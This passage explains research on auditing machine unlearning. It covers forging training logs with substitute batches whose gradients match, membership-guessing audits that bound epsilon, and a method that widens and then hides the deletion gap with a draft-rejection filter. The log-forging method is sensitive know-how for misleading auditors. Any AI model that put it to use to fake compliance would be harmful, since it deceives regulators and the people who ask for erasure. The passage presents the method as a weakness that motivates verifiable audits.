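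*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model's weights can't prove that data was unlearned, because different data can produce the same weights.

Each training step uses the average gradient of a small batch of records. Suppose a model has one weight, and a batch contains two records with gradients of 2 and 6. The second record belongs to someone who now wants it deleted. Two other records, with gradients of 3 and 5, have the same average of 4 and would have moved the weight by the same amount. The company could keep its model, list those two records in its training log instead, and claim that it never used the person's record.

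An auditor who repeats the logged steps may not catch this. The same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware, so the auditor has to accept small errors, and the company needs only a substitute batch whose result falls within that tolerance. Thudi and colleagues found such batches for standard models and datasets.

They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, so an auditor has to check what the company actually ran. They suggest verifiable computation, in which a company supplies evidence that it carried out a particular calculation correctly. To prevent the swap, the company would probably also have to commit to its list of training records before training, so it could not rewrite the list later.

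### Auditing the procedure

Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an audit of the procedure that doesn't depend on anyone's real deletion request:

1. The auditor picks a set of test batches and randomly selects half of them for training.
2. The auditor runs the company's training procedure on those batches and the retained data, then runs its unlearning procedure to remove the selected batches.
3. From the unlearned model alone, the auditor guesses which batches were in the training data and skips the uncertain ones.
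4. After many runs, the auditor converts the number of correct guesses into a minimum value for the ε of the unlearning guarantee.

The tests used CIFAR-100 images and text by Shakespeare. Two methods with mathematical guarantees gave very small minimum values of ε, which is consistent with those guarantees but doesn't prove them. Methods without guarantees, including gradient ascent and further training on the retain set, often gave values above 50. An ε of 50 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, so these methods offer practically no protection of this kind.

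This audit avoids much of the conflict with privacy, because the auditor can use artificial records and learn nothing about real requests. However, it requires many training runs, which would be impractical for a large language model. It also shows only what the procedure does, so the patient still needs evidence that the hospital applied it to their record. Like the usual definition of unlearning, it doesn't account for anyone who kept the original model.

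### Keeping the evidence inside the company

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, try to produce evidence about particular deletions while hiding it from the public. For each text, the company calculates

G = average over tokens of [log p_old(t) − log p_new(t)]

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities under the original and unlearned models. The evidence is that G is clearly higher for deleted texts than for retained ones. If the unlearning method leaves too small a difference, the company trains the model further until G reaches 6 for the deleted texts, which makes a typical token about 400 times less likely than before.

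Deliberate over-forgetting made deletions easier for outsiders to detect. A black-box attacker's advantage (the distance of the AUC from 0.5) rose from 0.10 to 0.30 with gradient ascent, and from 0.11 to 0.26 with another method, CEU.

To hide the evidence again, the company lets the *original* model draft each answer and calculates G for the draft. If G is too high, the company rejects the draft, and the next one has to avoid the rejected words. The user sees only a fluent substitute. Across eleven unlearning methods, this filter changed the range of the attacker's advantage from 0.10–0.37 to 0.11–0.15. It therefore makes the deletion harder to detect in most cases but does not hide it completely.

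The filter can also block legitimate answers. On the MUSE news articles, where removed and retained texts share many names and phrases, the average score on retained material fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

A bigger objection is that the company keeps using the original model, with everything it memorised, so a person who asked for erasure might reasonably say that the company has hidden the data instead of deleting it. Tiwary and colleagues also warn that the weights must stay secret, because an attacker who obtained them might use the widened gap to extract the deleted data. The company calculates the evidence itself, so the person has to trust either the company or an auditor with access to both models.

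### Who gets to see the proof

Confidential audits could resolve much of the conflict, because they can prove the deletion to the people who need proof without revealing it to those who shouldn't know. A patient who asks a hospital to delete their data already knows about the request, and a regulator can inspect the hospital's data, code and training records without telling an insurer. The danger comes from proof that anyone can check, such as a public list of deletions.

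Proving deletion privately also has risks. If the patient receives a certificate of deletion, an insurer could demand to see it. The hospital's audit log would also list the people who asked for deletion, and someone could steal it. A regulator might reduce both risks by inspecting a sample of requests and publishing only whether the hospital passed. But an audit can't erase model answers that outsiders have already saved, such as the insurer's monthly scores.

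The conflict with auditing is milder when a developer removes a hazardous subject. The removal is usually public, so the auditor would need to keep secret only the list of removed documents.
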